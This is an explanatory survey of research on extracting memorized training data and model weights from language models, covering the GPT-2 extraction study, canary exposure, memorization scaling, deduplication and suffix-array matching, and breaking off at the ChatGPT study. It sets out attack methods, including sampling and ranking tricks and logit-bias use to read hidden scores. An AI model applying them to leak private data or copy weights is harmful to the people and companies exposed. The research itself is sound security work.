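# Extracting training data and model weights from production language models through queries, 2019 to 2026

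## What a paying user can query and what the company keeps secret

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train these models on large collections of text, much of it from the public web, and then sell access to them. A model offered this way is called a production model. Customers use it through a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the company's computers and get text back. The company keeps the training data on its own machines, along with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers.

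Since 2019, security researchers have tested this secrecy by trying to recover passages of the training data or some of the weights from a model's answers to their queries. They have succeeded at both with models that OpenAI was selling at the time. Many of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and others at universities, so they usually could not check their findings against the original data or weights.

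Research on these attacks usually assumes query-only access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, code or training data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applies this strictly. Its attacker learns only what follows from the input and the output, and cannot use even the time a server takes to reply. The restriction matters because other researchers had shown in 2020 that an attacker with some access to the server running a model can recover the sizes of its internal layers.

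### How a model picks the next word

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Fifty tokens come to about 38 English words. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. It has about 100,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32,000 for LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta has released.

The model writes one token at a time. It first condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The designers choose the vector's length, called the hidden dimension or width, which ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models. The model's last weight matrix, the embedding projection layer, then turns the hidden vector into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A LLaMA model of width 4,096 produces 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, and the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models exploits this kind of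 difference in size.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If the vocabulary has $l$ tokens with logits $z_1, \dots, z_l$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The computer then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Many APIs let the customer adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. Lowering it favours the top-scoring tokens, and raising it makes unlikely ones more likely to be drawn.

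OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, has an example with real numbers. The prompt tells one of OpenAI's smaller chat models to act as auto-complete and finish the sentence "My least favorite TV show is". These were the three likeliest next tokens:

| Token | Logprob | Probability | Logit, counted from that of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | −0.479 | 61.94% | 2.50 |
| one | −1.729 | 17.75% | 1.25 |
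| the | −2.979 | 5.08% | 0 |

A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. A logprob of zero means the token is certain, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. The last column follows from the softmax formula. All tokens share the same denominator, so the gap between two logprobs equals the gap between their logits, here 1.25 at each step. The logits themselves remain unknown because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

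Reversing the calculation also recovers the probability of "My". The exponentials of 2.50, 1.25 and 0 are 12.18, 3.49 and 1. The rest of the vocabulary, which shares the remaining 15% of the probability, adds about 3.00, for a total of 19.67. Dividing 12.18 by 19.67 gives 61.9%.

### What the API returns and accepts

Every API of this kind returns text. Many have also returned logprobs for the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's 2023 tutorial lists a maximum of five tokens per position, and *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for OpenAI's chat API, lists a maximum of twenty. Google offers the same range for its Gemini models (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Developers use logprobs for ordinary tasks such as sorting customer reviews, where a program can pass a review to a human when the top two labels score almost the same.

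Customers can also change the scores with logit bias, a setting that adds a number of their choice to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100, and at the time of the 2024 attack it accepted them for at most 300 tokens per query. In the example above, a bias of 2.5 on "the" would raise its score to that of "My", giving each a probability of 39.5% and lowering "one" to 11.3%. A bias of 100 practically forces a token and −100 practically bans it, so developers can use the setting to keep an unwanted word out of the answers. A user who also requests logprobs can push any token into the top five and read a score that the API would not otherwise have shown.

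Some companies also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads sample prompts with the desired answers, the company trains a copy of the model further on them, and the customer can then query the altered copy. The company still keeps the weights, but the customer gains some control over how the model behaves.

OpenAI now gives customers less of this access than it used to. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the logprob and temperature settings whenever a model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so its customers see no scores. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. It gave no reason in its notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and 23 October for the remaining versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and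 gpt-4. Researchers ran several of the best-known extraction experiments on these models, and the shutdowns leave outsiders without an ordinary way to repeat them.

### What stays secret, and why

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023), published when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, gives no "details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or the training method, citing competition and safety. Google also withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, released around the same time. Carlini and colleagues explain that companies keep these details secret because the models are expensive to train, which makes their design worth hiding from rivals, and because a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it.

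Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, presume that companies also keep training data secret to hide how they collect it and to protect the private, user-specific or licensed text it contains. Keeping the dataset secret does little to protect a person's phone number, however, if the model will output it on request. Companies may also be concerned about copyright suits, though the GPT-4 report doesn't mention this motive. Anthropic settled one such suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion in 2025.

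Disclosure has not improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, so the size of the drop deserves some caution. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about, and OpenAI and Google both scored lower than in 2024.

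### Base models and chat models

Training happens in stages, and the differences between them determine which attacks are possible. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model learns only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which treats any input as the start of a document and continues it. For example, if the prompt is the opening of a news article, the model continues the article.

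Further training turns a base model into an aligned chat model, which converses, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers first tune the model on instructions, then reward it for answers that people rate highly under the company's guidelines. Some models get only part of this training. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for example, was tuned to follow instructions but not to converse, which made it a useful comparison for researchers.

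Someone looking for memorized text would like to type the first line of a document and have the model continue it. A base model allows this, but a chat service inserts the user's text into a template. The template starts with a general instruction from the company or developer, uses markers to show who is speaking, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model begins writing only after that last marker, which the user cannot remove, so a half-finished sentence always reaches the model as a finished message that needs a reply.

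In the television example, the prompt included an instruction to auto-complete, but the most likely next token by a wide margin was "My", which restarts the sentence instead of continuing it.

A user can still ask the model in words to continue a text, but its training in how to answer affects the response. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage about the BBC that broke off at "The total number of staff is" and asked it to repeat the passage and continue it. ChatGPT apologized that the information was incomplete and began a conventional answer about the broadcaster. The researchers later showed that the model had memorized the passage. They are right to treat the template and the learned evasion as separate obstacles, because even a model with no tendency to refuse would be hard to get to continue a document from the middle.

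### Two kinds of leak

A model's answers can reveal its training text, and they can also reveal its weights or dimensions. Leaked training text may expose someone's contact details or reproduce an author's book, while leaked weights or dimensions mainly hurt the company that paid for the training. Training text leaks through the model's ordinary written output. The 2024 attack on the last layer instead used numerical scores and the logit bias setting.

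Researchers call the second kind of leak model stealing, which means learning a model's weights, structure or behaviour from its answers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want a copy that performs about as well on some task and those who want a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input. Distillation, which means training a second model on the answers of the first, serves the first, more modest goal and leaves the original weights unknown. The 2024 attack aimed to recover the weights of one layer.

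The central term for training text is memorization, and Nasr and colleagues define two forms of it. Here $\mathbb{X}$ is the training set and $\text{Gen}(p)$ is the model's output for a prompt $p$.

- **Extractable memorization:** a string $x$ in $\mathbb{X}$ counts as extractable if someone without access to $\mathbb{X}$ can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.
- **Discoverable memorization:** if $\mathbb{X}$ contains a passage made of a beginning $p$ followed directly by $x$, then $x$ counts as discoverable if $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.

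Their experiments require a word-for-word match of at least 50 tokens. To choose that length, they looked at news articles written after their largest datasets were compiled, found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure.

Suppose the training data includes a page from a small museum's website. If a researcher who holds the data gives the model the page's first paragraph and the model returns the second verbatim, the second paragraph is discoverable. Now suppose an outsider who has never seen the page sends millions of other prompts, and the paragraph never appears. It is not extractable for that outsider so far, though they might still type the museum's opening paragraph by luck or good guessing. In practice, "not extractable" means that nobody has extracted the string within some limited number of queries.

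Nasr and colleagues compared discoverable memorization with what an attacker could extract from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. They prompted the model with random snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. The output contained 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable strings in their sample. It also contained 618 strings that the test for discoverable memorization had missed. The researchers suspect the test missed them because it followed only the model's most likely continuation, whereas sampling tries many. Discoverable memorization is therefore a fair guide to what an attacker might obtain, but not a strict upper limit.

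Both definitions cover only long verbatim passages, which are just part of what people mean when they say a model remembers something. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is recalling a fact that may have appeared in thousands of different sentences in its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) exclude such recall from their counts, but they add that it can still do harm when the fact is a private person's phone number.

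In membership inference, the attacker recovers no new text but tests whether a text they already have was in the training data. They look for a change in the model's behaviour that comes from training on that particular text, which can fail when the text repeats what the model learned elsewhere. Confirming that a hospital record was in the training data could be damaging even if the model never reproduces a line of it.

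Researchers who find a leak of training data or model weights usually tell the affected company first and publish after a set period, commonly 90 days. This custom is called responsible disclosure. Nasr and colleagues found their attack on ChatGPT on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing their paper. The delay gives the company time to respond, so a published attack may no longer work when others try it.

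## 2019 to 2022: pulling memorized text out of GPT-2

In the late 2010s, many researchers thought a language model would reveal its training text only if it had overfitted, meaning that it predicted its training text much better than other text of the same kind. Developers guard against overfitting by stopping training once predictions on held-out text no longer improve, so models trained this way seemed safe. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), presented at a security conference in 2019, Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by planting secrets in the training data of small models and trying to extract them.

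### Planted secrets

Their first experiment used 5 MB of financial news and a model with about 600,000 weights, which was small even at the time. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to the news and stopped training when the model's predictions on held-out text were at their best. When they typed the sentence up to the first two to four digits of the number and had the model repeatedly pick the most likely next character, it completed the number.

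To measure the effect, the researchers planted what they called canaries, random secrets in a fixed format. One was "The random number is 281265017", with nine digits drawn at random. If the model has learned nothing from the canary, it should give that number no special preference over any other. After training, the researchers therefore sorted all the possible numbers by the probability the model gave them and looked up the position of the planted one, its rank. Where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible secrets, the canary's exposure is

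$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Nine digits allow a billion numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 29.9. One ranked thousandth has about 19.9, and one halfway down the list has 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In the experiment, 281265017 ranked first. The model gave the second-ranked number, 281265117, which differs by one digit, about a fifteenth of the probability it gave the first.

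An attacker can find the number without scoring all billion candidates. The researchers wrote a search program that builds the number digit by digit, always extending the most likely partial number. It found the canary in about 100,000 queries. To check that high exposure means a secret can be extracted, they also ran the search on models that had memorized a canary to different degrees. They estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so the estimates could slightly exceed the true maximum of 30. The search always recovered the secret when the estimate was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

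Overfitting had little to do with the memorization. The researchers trained a model on a twentieth of the news, so little that it was bound to overfit, and tracked the canary's exposure during training. Exposure rose while the model was still improving and peaked after ten passes through the data, when its predictions on new text were best. Two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and weight decay, did not stop the memorization. Neither did rounding each weight to one of 256 values, which shrank the model to about a third of the size of the compressed news, too small to hold a copy of the whole dataset.

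Differential privacy was the only defence that worked. It caps how much any single training example can change the weights, then adds random noise. This cut the canary's exposure from 31 to between 1 and 3. Models trained this way predicted new text somewhat less well and took 10 to 100 times as long to train.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. They trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had published after the company's collapse, and tried to extract ten social security and credit card numbers that the employees had sent one another. They recovered three.

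The study's largest test was on Google's Smart Compose, a commercial product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Two of the five authors worked at Google, so the company was testing its own model. There was no measurable memorization of canaries that appeared only a few times among a billion training sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, still far too low for the search program to find it.

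Researchers still use canaries, for example in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of what models memorize during fine-tuning. But canaries only help someone who can add text to the training data. An outsider attacking a finished model has to recover text that someone else put in the training data, usually without knowing what it might be.

### The first attack on a large model

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, from an outsider's position. OpenAI trained the largest version, which has 1.5 billion weights, with about 12 passes through 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 had hardly overfitted, since its average error was only about 10% lower on the training text than on other text. On the old view, it should therefore have leaked almost nothing.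 That view was still taken seriously. In a 2020 submission to the US patent office, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had called the likely copying from any given work "at most, *de minimis*".

The researchers picked GPT-2 partly because an attack on it could do little damage. Anyone could download its weights, and its training text came from the public web. OpenAI had never released the collected dataset, so the researchers could not accidentally design an attack that relied on knowing it. They limited themselves to query-only access, using just the generated text and the probabilities. These conditions were realistic, but the study did not attack a product, and it assumed the attacker could get the probability of any text, which some products don't allow.

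Their first attempt was simple. They gave GPT-2 nothing but the token that marks the start of a document and let it write 256 tokens, drawing each one from the 40 likeliest. They did this 200,000 times and sorted the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathcal{P} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

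where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means it gave the tokens a probability of one half on average (strictly, on the geometric average). Memorized text should score low because the model has seen it before.

The method found the full text of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, but nothing rare. Several hundred of the samples were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines. Many of the other low-scoring samples repeated a single phrase over and over. Language models assign very high probability to such repetition, even when no page in the training data contains it.

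### Better samples and a better ranking

To get more variety, the researchers produced two more sets of 200,000 samples. For one, they started the temperature at 10, which makes the first choices nearly random, and lowered it to the normal value of 1 over the first 20 tokens. The model could then generate an unusual opening and still reproduce a memorized passage accurately once it had begun one. For the other, they started each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from ordinary web pages. They took these from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, instead of following Reddit links as OpenAI had, so that the prompts would rarely come from the training data.

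The harder problem was to tell memorized text from text that is merely easy to predict. The researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with other measures of how predictable the text was. One measure came from zlib, a common file compression program that has no information about web text but compresses repetition well. They divided the logarithm of the perplexity by the number of bits zlib needed to store the text. A low value suggested memorization, because GPT-2 predicted the text well even though zlib could not compress it much.

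Two invented samples, each 256 tokens long, illustrate the effect. Sample A is a contact page the model has memorized from a fictional pump manufacturer, full of names, addresses and part numbers. Sample B is the sentence "See you soon." written 64 times. The perplexities are made up, and the compressed sizes are rough estimates.

| Sample | Perplexity | Logarithm of perplexity | Size after zlib | Ratio × 10,000 |
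|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: memorized contact page | 1.5 | 0.405 | 4,000 bits | 1.0 |
| B: repeated sentence | 1.2 | 0.182 | 240 bits | 7.6 |

B ranks first by perplexity alone, but zlib can store it as one short sentence plus an instruction to repeat it, so dividing by the compressed size raises its score. A, the contact page, barely compresses, and text that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib cannot shrink may be memorized. Newly written prose with the same compressed size as A and a perplexity of 10 would score 5.8, so A also stands out from ordinary writing.

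Two other rankings compared GPT-2's predictions with those of its smaller versions, which have less room to memorize rare text. Another compared the sample with a lower-case copy, since a memorized headline becomes much harder to predict without its capitals. The last used the best-predicted stretch of 50 tokens, to catch a memorized passage in the middle of new text. Including plain perplexity, there were six rankings, and applying each to the three sets of samples gave 18 combinations. For each combination, the researchers picked 100 samples from the top 1,000, mostly from near the top, and left out near-copies.

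### Checking 1,800 candidates

One of four authors then searched the web for each of the 1,800 candidates and marked it as memorized if a substantial part of it appeared word for word on some page. A match was only indirect evidence, because the page might not have been in GPT-2's training data, so the researchers also sent all 1,800 candidates to GPT-2's creators at OpenAI. OpenAI searched the training set for each candidate and, for some strings, counted the exact number of occurrences.

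Only OpenAI could have done that check. The study was partly a collaboration with the company, where two of the paper's twelve authors worked (another four worked at Google). The check makes the confirmed finds more trustworthy than those of most later studies, whose authors had to use substitutes for the secret training data.

The final count was 604 distinct memorized samples, about a third of the candidates. The proportion memorized depended heavily on the method. The table gives the number of memorized samples in each set of 100 candidates.

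| Ranking | Start token only | High temperature at first | Web text as prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The combination of zlib and web prompts did best, at 67%, but most of what zlib found was fairly common text such as headlines and licences. It found only one random-looking string that could be a password or key. The comparisons with the small and medium versions of GPT-2 were more worrying because they found 13 and 10 such strings.

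### What the 604 samples contained

The researchers sorted the finds by hand. A sample could belong to several categories, so the numbers add up to more than 604. These were the largest groups:

| Category | Samples |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items, such as games or countries | 54 |
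| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Working web addresses | 50 |
| Names of private individuals | 46 |
| Advertising | 45 |
| Random-looking strings | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
| Program code | 31 |
| Configuration files | 30 |

Most of this is harmless, but the personal data is more troubling, even in modest amounts. Of the 32 samples with contact details, half concerned businesses and half concerned private individuals. One sample correctly gave a man's name, work address, email address, phone number and fax number. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, calls him Peter W. The team got his permission before using the example. His details were already on the web as contact information for a software project, but he had not put them there for a text generator to repeat to strangers. GPT-2 also mixed memorized facts into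 false stories. One sample described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but identified the killer as someone who had died in the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando.

To separate such cases from the recall of common text, Carlini and colleagues introduced the term *k*-eidetic memorization, after eidetic (photographic) memory. A string $s$ is $k$-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most $k$ documents of the training set $\mathbb{X}$:

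$$|\{x \in \mathbb{X} : s \subseteq x\}| \leq k$$

For GPT-2, each web page counts as one document. The MIT licence appears on thousands of pages, so it counts as $k$-eidetic memorization only when $k$ is very large, and a model's ability to recite it is not a concern. Text that appears on fewer pages is more likely to be something that was never meant to be widely shared.

The strings with a $k$ of 1 included the usernames of six people in a chat log, a 36-character identifier of the kind programs generate at random, and nine other random-looking strings of 10 to 87 characters. Because $k$ counts documents, a string with a $k$ of 1 can still appear many times within its one document. The 87-character string appeared 10 times on its page, and the other eight appeared between 22 and 311 times on theirs. So GPT-2 had memorized text from a single page, but these nine strings are not evidence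 that it had memorized anything it saw only once per pass through the training data. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages, but this did not remove repetition within a page.

A page on pastebin.com, a site for sharing plain text, gave the researchers a natural experiment because it listed links to Reddit posts, some of them many times. They prompted GPT-2 with the beginning that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest model produced every link that appeared at least 33 times on the page. The medium model produced only some of those links, and the smallest produced none. Memorization seemed to depend heavily on both repetition and model size.

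The 604 samples were an undercount of what GPT-2 had memorized, because the team had inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples and had used crude prompts. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with 25 correct digits of pi, but given "pi is 3.14159" it produced 799. The researchers could also extend some of the memorized passages far beyond the original 256 tokens, in one case through a source code file of 1,450 lines.

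OpenAI's commercial models showed early signs of the same weakness. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was available only through an API, but Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* that the team's December 2020 blog post also showed GPT-3 producing a full page of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

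### How memorization grows

The GPT-2 study gave only a minimum for how much a model memorizes. To find the total, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used models with public training data, so they didn't need a company to give permission or confirm anything. These were the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were all trained on The Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text.

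They measured discoverable memorization by checking whether a model returned the last 50 tokens of passages from The Pile. They tested about 50,000 passages at each passage length from 50 to 500 tokens. The sample included far more repeated passages than a random one would, because heavily repeated text is too rare in a random sample to study. Its percentages show how memorization changes, but they are a poor estimate of the share of The Pile that a model has memorized.

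Memorization rose steadily with model size, and a model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so good guessing can account for only a small part of its result.

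Repetition had a similar effect. The models rarely returned passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the rate rose steadily each time the number of copies was multiplied by a given factor, up to about 900 copies. Longer prompts also recovered more text. Given the preceding 50 tokens of the original text, the largest model returned 33% of the passages, and given 450 tokens it returned 65%. Some memorized text therefore comes out only if the person asking already has most of a page of it. This makes casual leaks less likely, but a company that tests its model with short prompts will miss a lot of memorized text.

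To estimate how much of The Pile the largest GPT-Neo model had memorized in total, the researchers sampled passages at random and discounted those that GPT-2 could also complete. They concluded that the model had memorized at least 1% of the dataset.

These trends hold within a family of models but shouldn't be assumed to hold for others. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that overlaps with The Pile, and the larger ones also memorized more. Yet the OPT model with 66 billion weights had memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Careful data preparation or small differences in the data's content might explain this. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to OPT's training set.

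### Removing the duplicates

If repetition drives memorization, deduplication (removing repeated text before training) is an easy way to reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined how much repetition remained in datasets whose makers had already tried to remove it. In C4, a widely used collection of web text, they found a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations that occurred 61,036 times.

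The researchers wrote two programs to remove duplicated text. The first finds every stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies, which removed about 7% of the tokens in C4. The second finds groups of nearly identical documents, such as thousands of airline advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates, and keeps one from each group. The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion weights, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, and had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After two passes through the training data, 1.57% of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 were in copied passages of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.17% for the first cleaned version and 0.26% for the second. Overall, the models trained on the cleaned versions predicted new text as well as the one trained on the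 original, or slightly better.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) revisited the GPT-2 attack in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* and found that models produce a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. Repetition also made copied text easier to recognize. The zlib, lower-case and smaller-model rankings did little better than chance at telling memorized samples from new ones when the passages occurred only once. They then generated a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 distinct training passages of 400 characters, and the one trained on the version without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

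Kandpal and colleagues concluded that the GPT-2 attack worked largely because of duplicates, and that earlier work may have overestimated the danger to models trained on deduplicated data. The evidence for the first point is strong, and it fits the strings that appeared dozens of times on a single page in GPT-2's training data. The second point is less certain, because when Carlini and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' models in 2022, deduplication had cut memorization to a third for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data but did not help with passages that had more than about 100. They argue that any program fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some kinds of duplicates, and that the most repeated texts have the most variants to miss.

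A later comparison is even less encouraging. Pythia, another family of open models, has two versions of each size, one trained on The Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each model. The standard version with 6.9 billion weights produced 1,281,172 distinct memorized strings of 50 tokens, and the deduplicated version produced 1,313,758. The methods called deduplication evidently vary widely in effectiveness.

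Developers quickly adopted deduplication. Cleaner data and better predictions are enough reason to do it, regardless of the effect on privacy. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 were by then the only models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B known to have skipped it, though some developers had not described their data in enough detail to tell. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists deduplication as an ordinary step in preparing training data.

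### Six hundred strings against one percent

By 2022, there were two very different estimates of how much training data language models had memorized. Attackers had recovered 604 samples from GPT-2. Even if every sample had been copied in full from the training data, together they would make up roughly 0.6 MB of its 40 GB, or less than 0.002%. Researchers who had the training data could show that models of similar or somewhat larger size had memorized about 1% of it.

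Nasr and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the difference. A model might output most of its memorized text only when prompted with the words that precede it in the training data, which an outsider doesn't have. In that case the 1% would matter little in practice. Or the existing attacks might already have been producing large amounts of training text, and nobody had noticed because people had to look up each sample by hand. In 2023 they automated the checking and found 165,628 distinct memorized strings in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output, which showed that the second explanation was mostly right.

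## 2023: making ChatGPT emit its training data

In the GPT-2 study, people looked up every candidate on the web, and OpenAI then searched its own training set. Hand searches are too slow for millions of outputs, and OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's output with public web text. Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI, which made the study more independent than the GPT-2 study, but they report no confirmation from anyone who had the real training data.

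### How to search terabytes of text

To check whether a model had copied a passage, the researchers searched the training data with a suffix array, an index that Lee and colleagues had already used to find duplicates. They had billions of tokens of output to check against trillions of tokens of training data, so reading through the training data from start to finish for each passage would have taken far too long.

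A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, one starting at each letter. A suffix array sorts them alphabetically and stores only their starting positions, counted from zero:

| Place in the list | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 3 | ana |
| 3 | 1 | anana |
| 4 | 0 | banana |
| 5 | 4 | na |
| 6 | 2 | nana |

Any string that occurs in a text is the beginning of one of the text's suffixes, so a program can look it up the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. To find "nan", the program starts near the middle of the list, at "anana". Because "nan" comes later alphabetically, the program discards the first three entries and tries the middle of the rest, "na". Again "nan" comes later, so only "nana" remains. It begins with "nan", so the string occurs in the text, starting at position 2. A search for "nab"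 would follow the same steps and fail at the last one.

Each step halves the list, so a text twice as long needs only one more step, and a list of a trillion entries needs about 40. To index a training set, the researchers joined its documents into one long string and sorted that string's suffixes. Ready-made tools now exist for this kind of search. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) used one called Infini-gram-mini to measure how much of a song or book appears word for word in a large collection of text.

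### A stand-in for the secret data

To check models with secret training data, Nasr and colleagues needed something to search. They merged four of the largest public training sets into a comparison corpus, which they named AUXDATASET:

| Collection | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 400 GB | Mixed sources, including Wikipedia, code and web pages |
| RefinedWeb | 1,080 GB | Web pages, part of the training data of the Falcon models |
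| RedPajama | 2,240 GB | Mixed sources, chosen to imitate LLaMA's training data |
| Dolma | 5,600 GB | Mostly web pages, with some code and scientific papers |

The researchers measured these sizes after converting the text to tokens and removing some duplicate documents, which is probably why The Pile takes up only half its usual 800 GB. The data totals about nine terabytes, and its suffix array takes up 45 terabytes. That is too much for one computer's memory, so the researchers split the array into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on a single machine with 176 processor cores. Moving data to and from storage took more than half of that time.

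If a model outputs a long, varied passage that also appears word for word on a web page, coincidence is very unlikely, so its training data almost certainly included a copy. A match in this corpus doesn't show, however, that OpenAI used the same collections.

The opposite error, missing text that was memorized, is much more common. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on pages that are not in the corpus, or on licensed text that was never on the public web, and the program would miss any passage copied from either. It also misses copies with even one changed word. The count is therefore a lower bound on the memorized text in the outputs. The researchers had some reason to think the bound was useful, because models mostly memorize text with many copies, and such text is likely to be in the corpus at least once.

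### Why a match needs 50 tokens

Only long matches are unlikely to occur by chance, so the researchers set the minimum at 50 tokens, twice the longest overlap they had found by chance between news articles. They also required the text to be varied enough to rule out blank space and lists of numbers. The 50-token minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and a lower one would have produced more matches. But the overall trends stayed similar when they tried other lengths, so a model that had memorized more than another at 50 tokens also did so at 40 or 100.

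Shorter matches would be weak evidence of memorization. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compares code inside and outside a training set. On average, 76.9% of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive units of text) in the outside code also occurred in the training set. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search of the same nine-terabyte corpus for matches of 50 characters, roughly ten tokens. One match, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, was a phrase anyone might write without having read it: "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across".

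Even a long match may not prove that a text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues that a model may complete a passage correctly even when the passage was not in the data. Whether a text counts as part of the training data also depends on the definition used. This is a serious problem for tests that supply the start of a text and ask for the rest. It is less of a problem when the prompt contains none of the output text, as in the attack on ChatGPT.

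### Open models first

Before turning to ChatGPT, the researchers tried the existing GPT-2 attack on 17 models whose weights anyone can download, including nine whose training data was also public. They prompted each model with hundreds of millions of random five-token snippets from 100 MB of Wikipedia text and collected a billion tokens of output per model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Share of output tokens in memorized strings | Distinct memorized strings |
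|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 38,941 |

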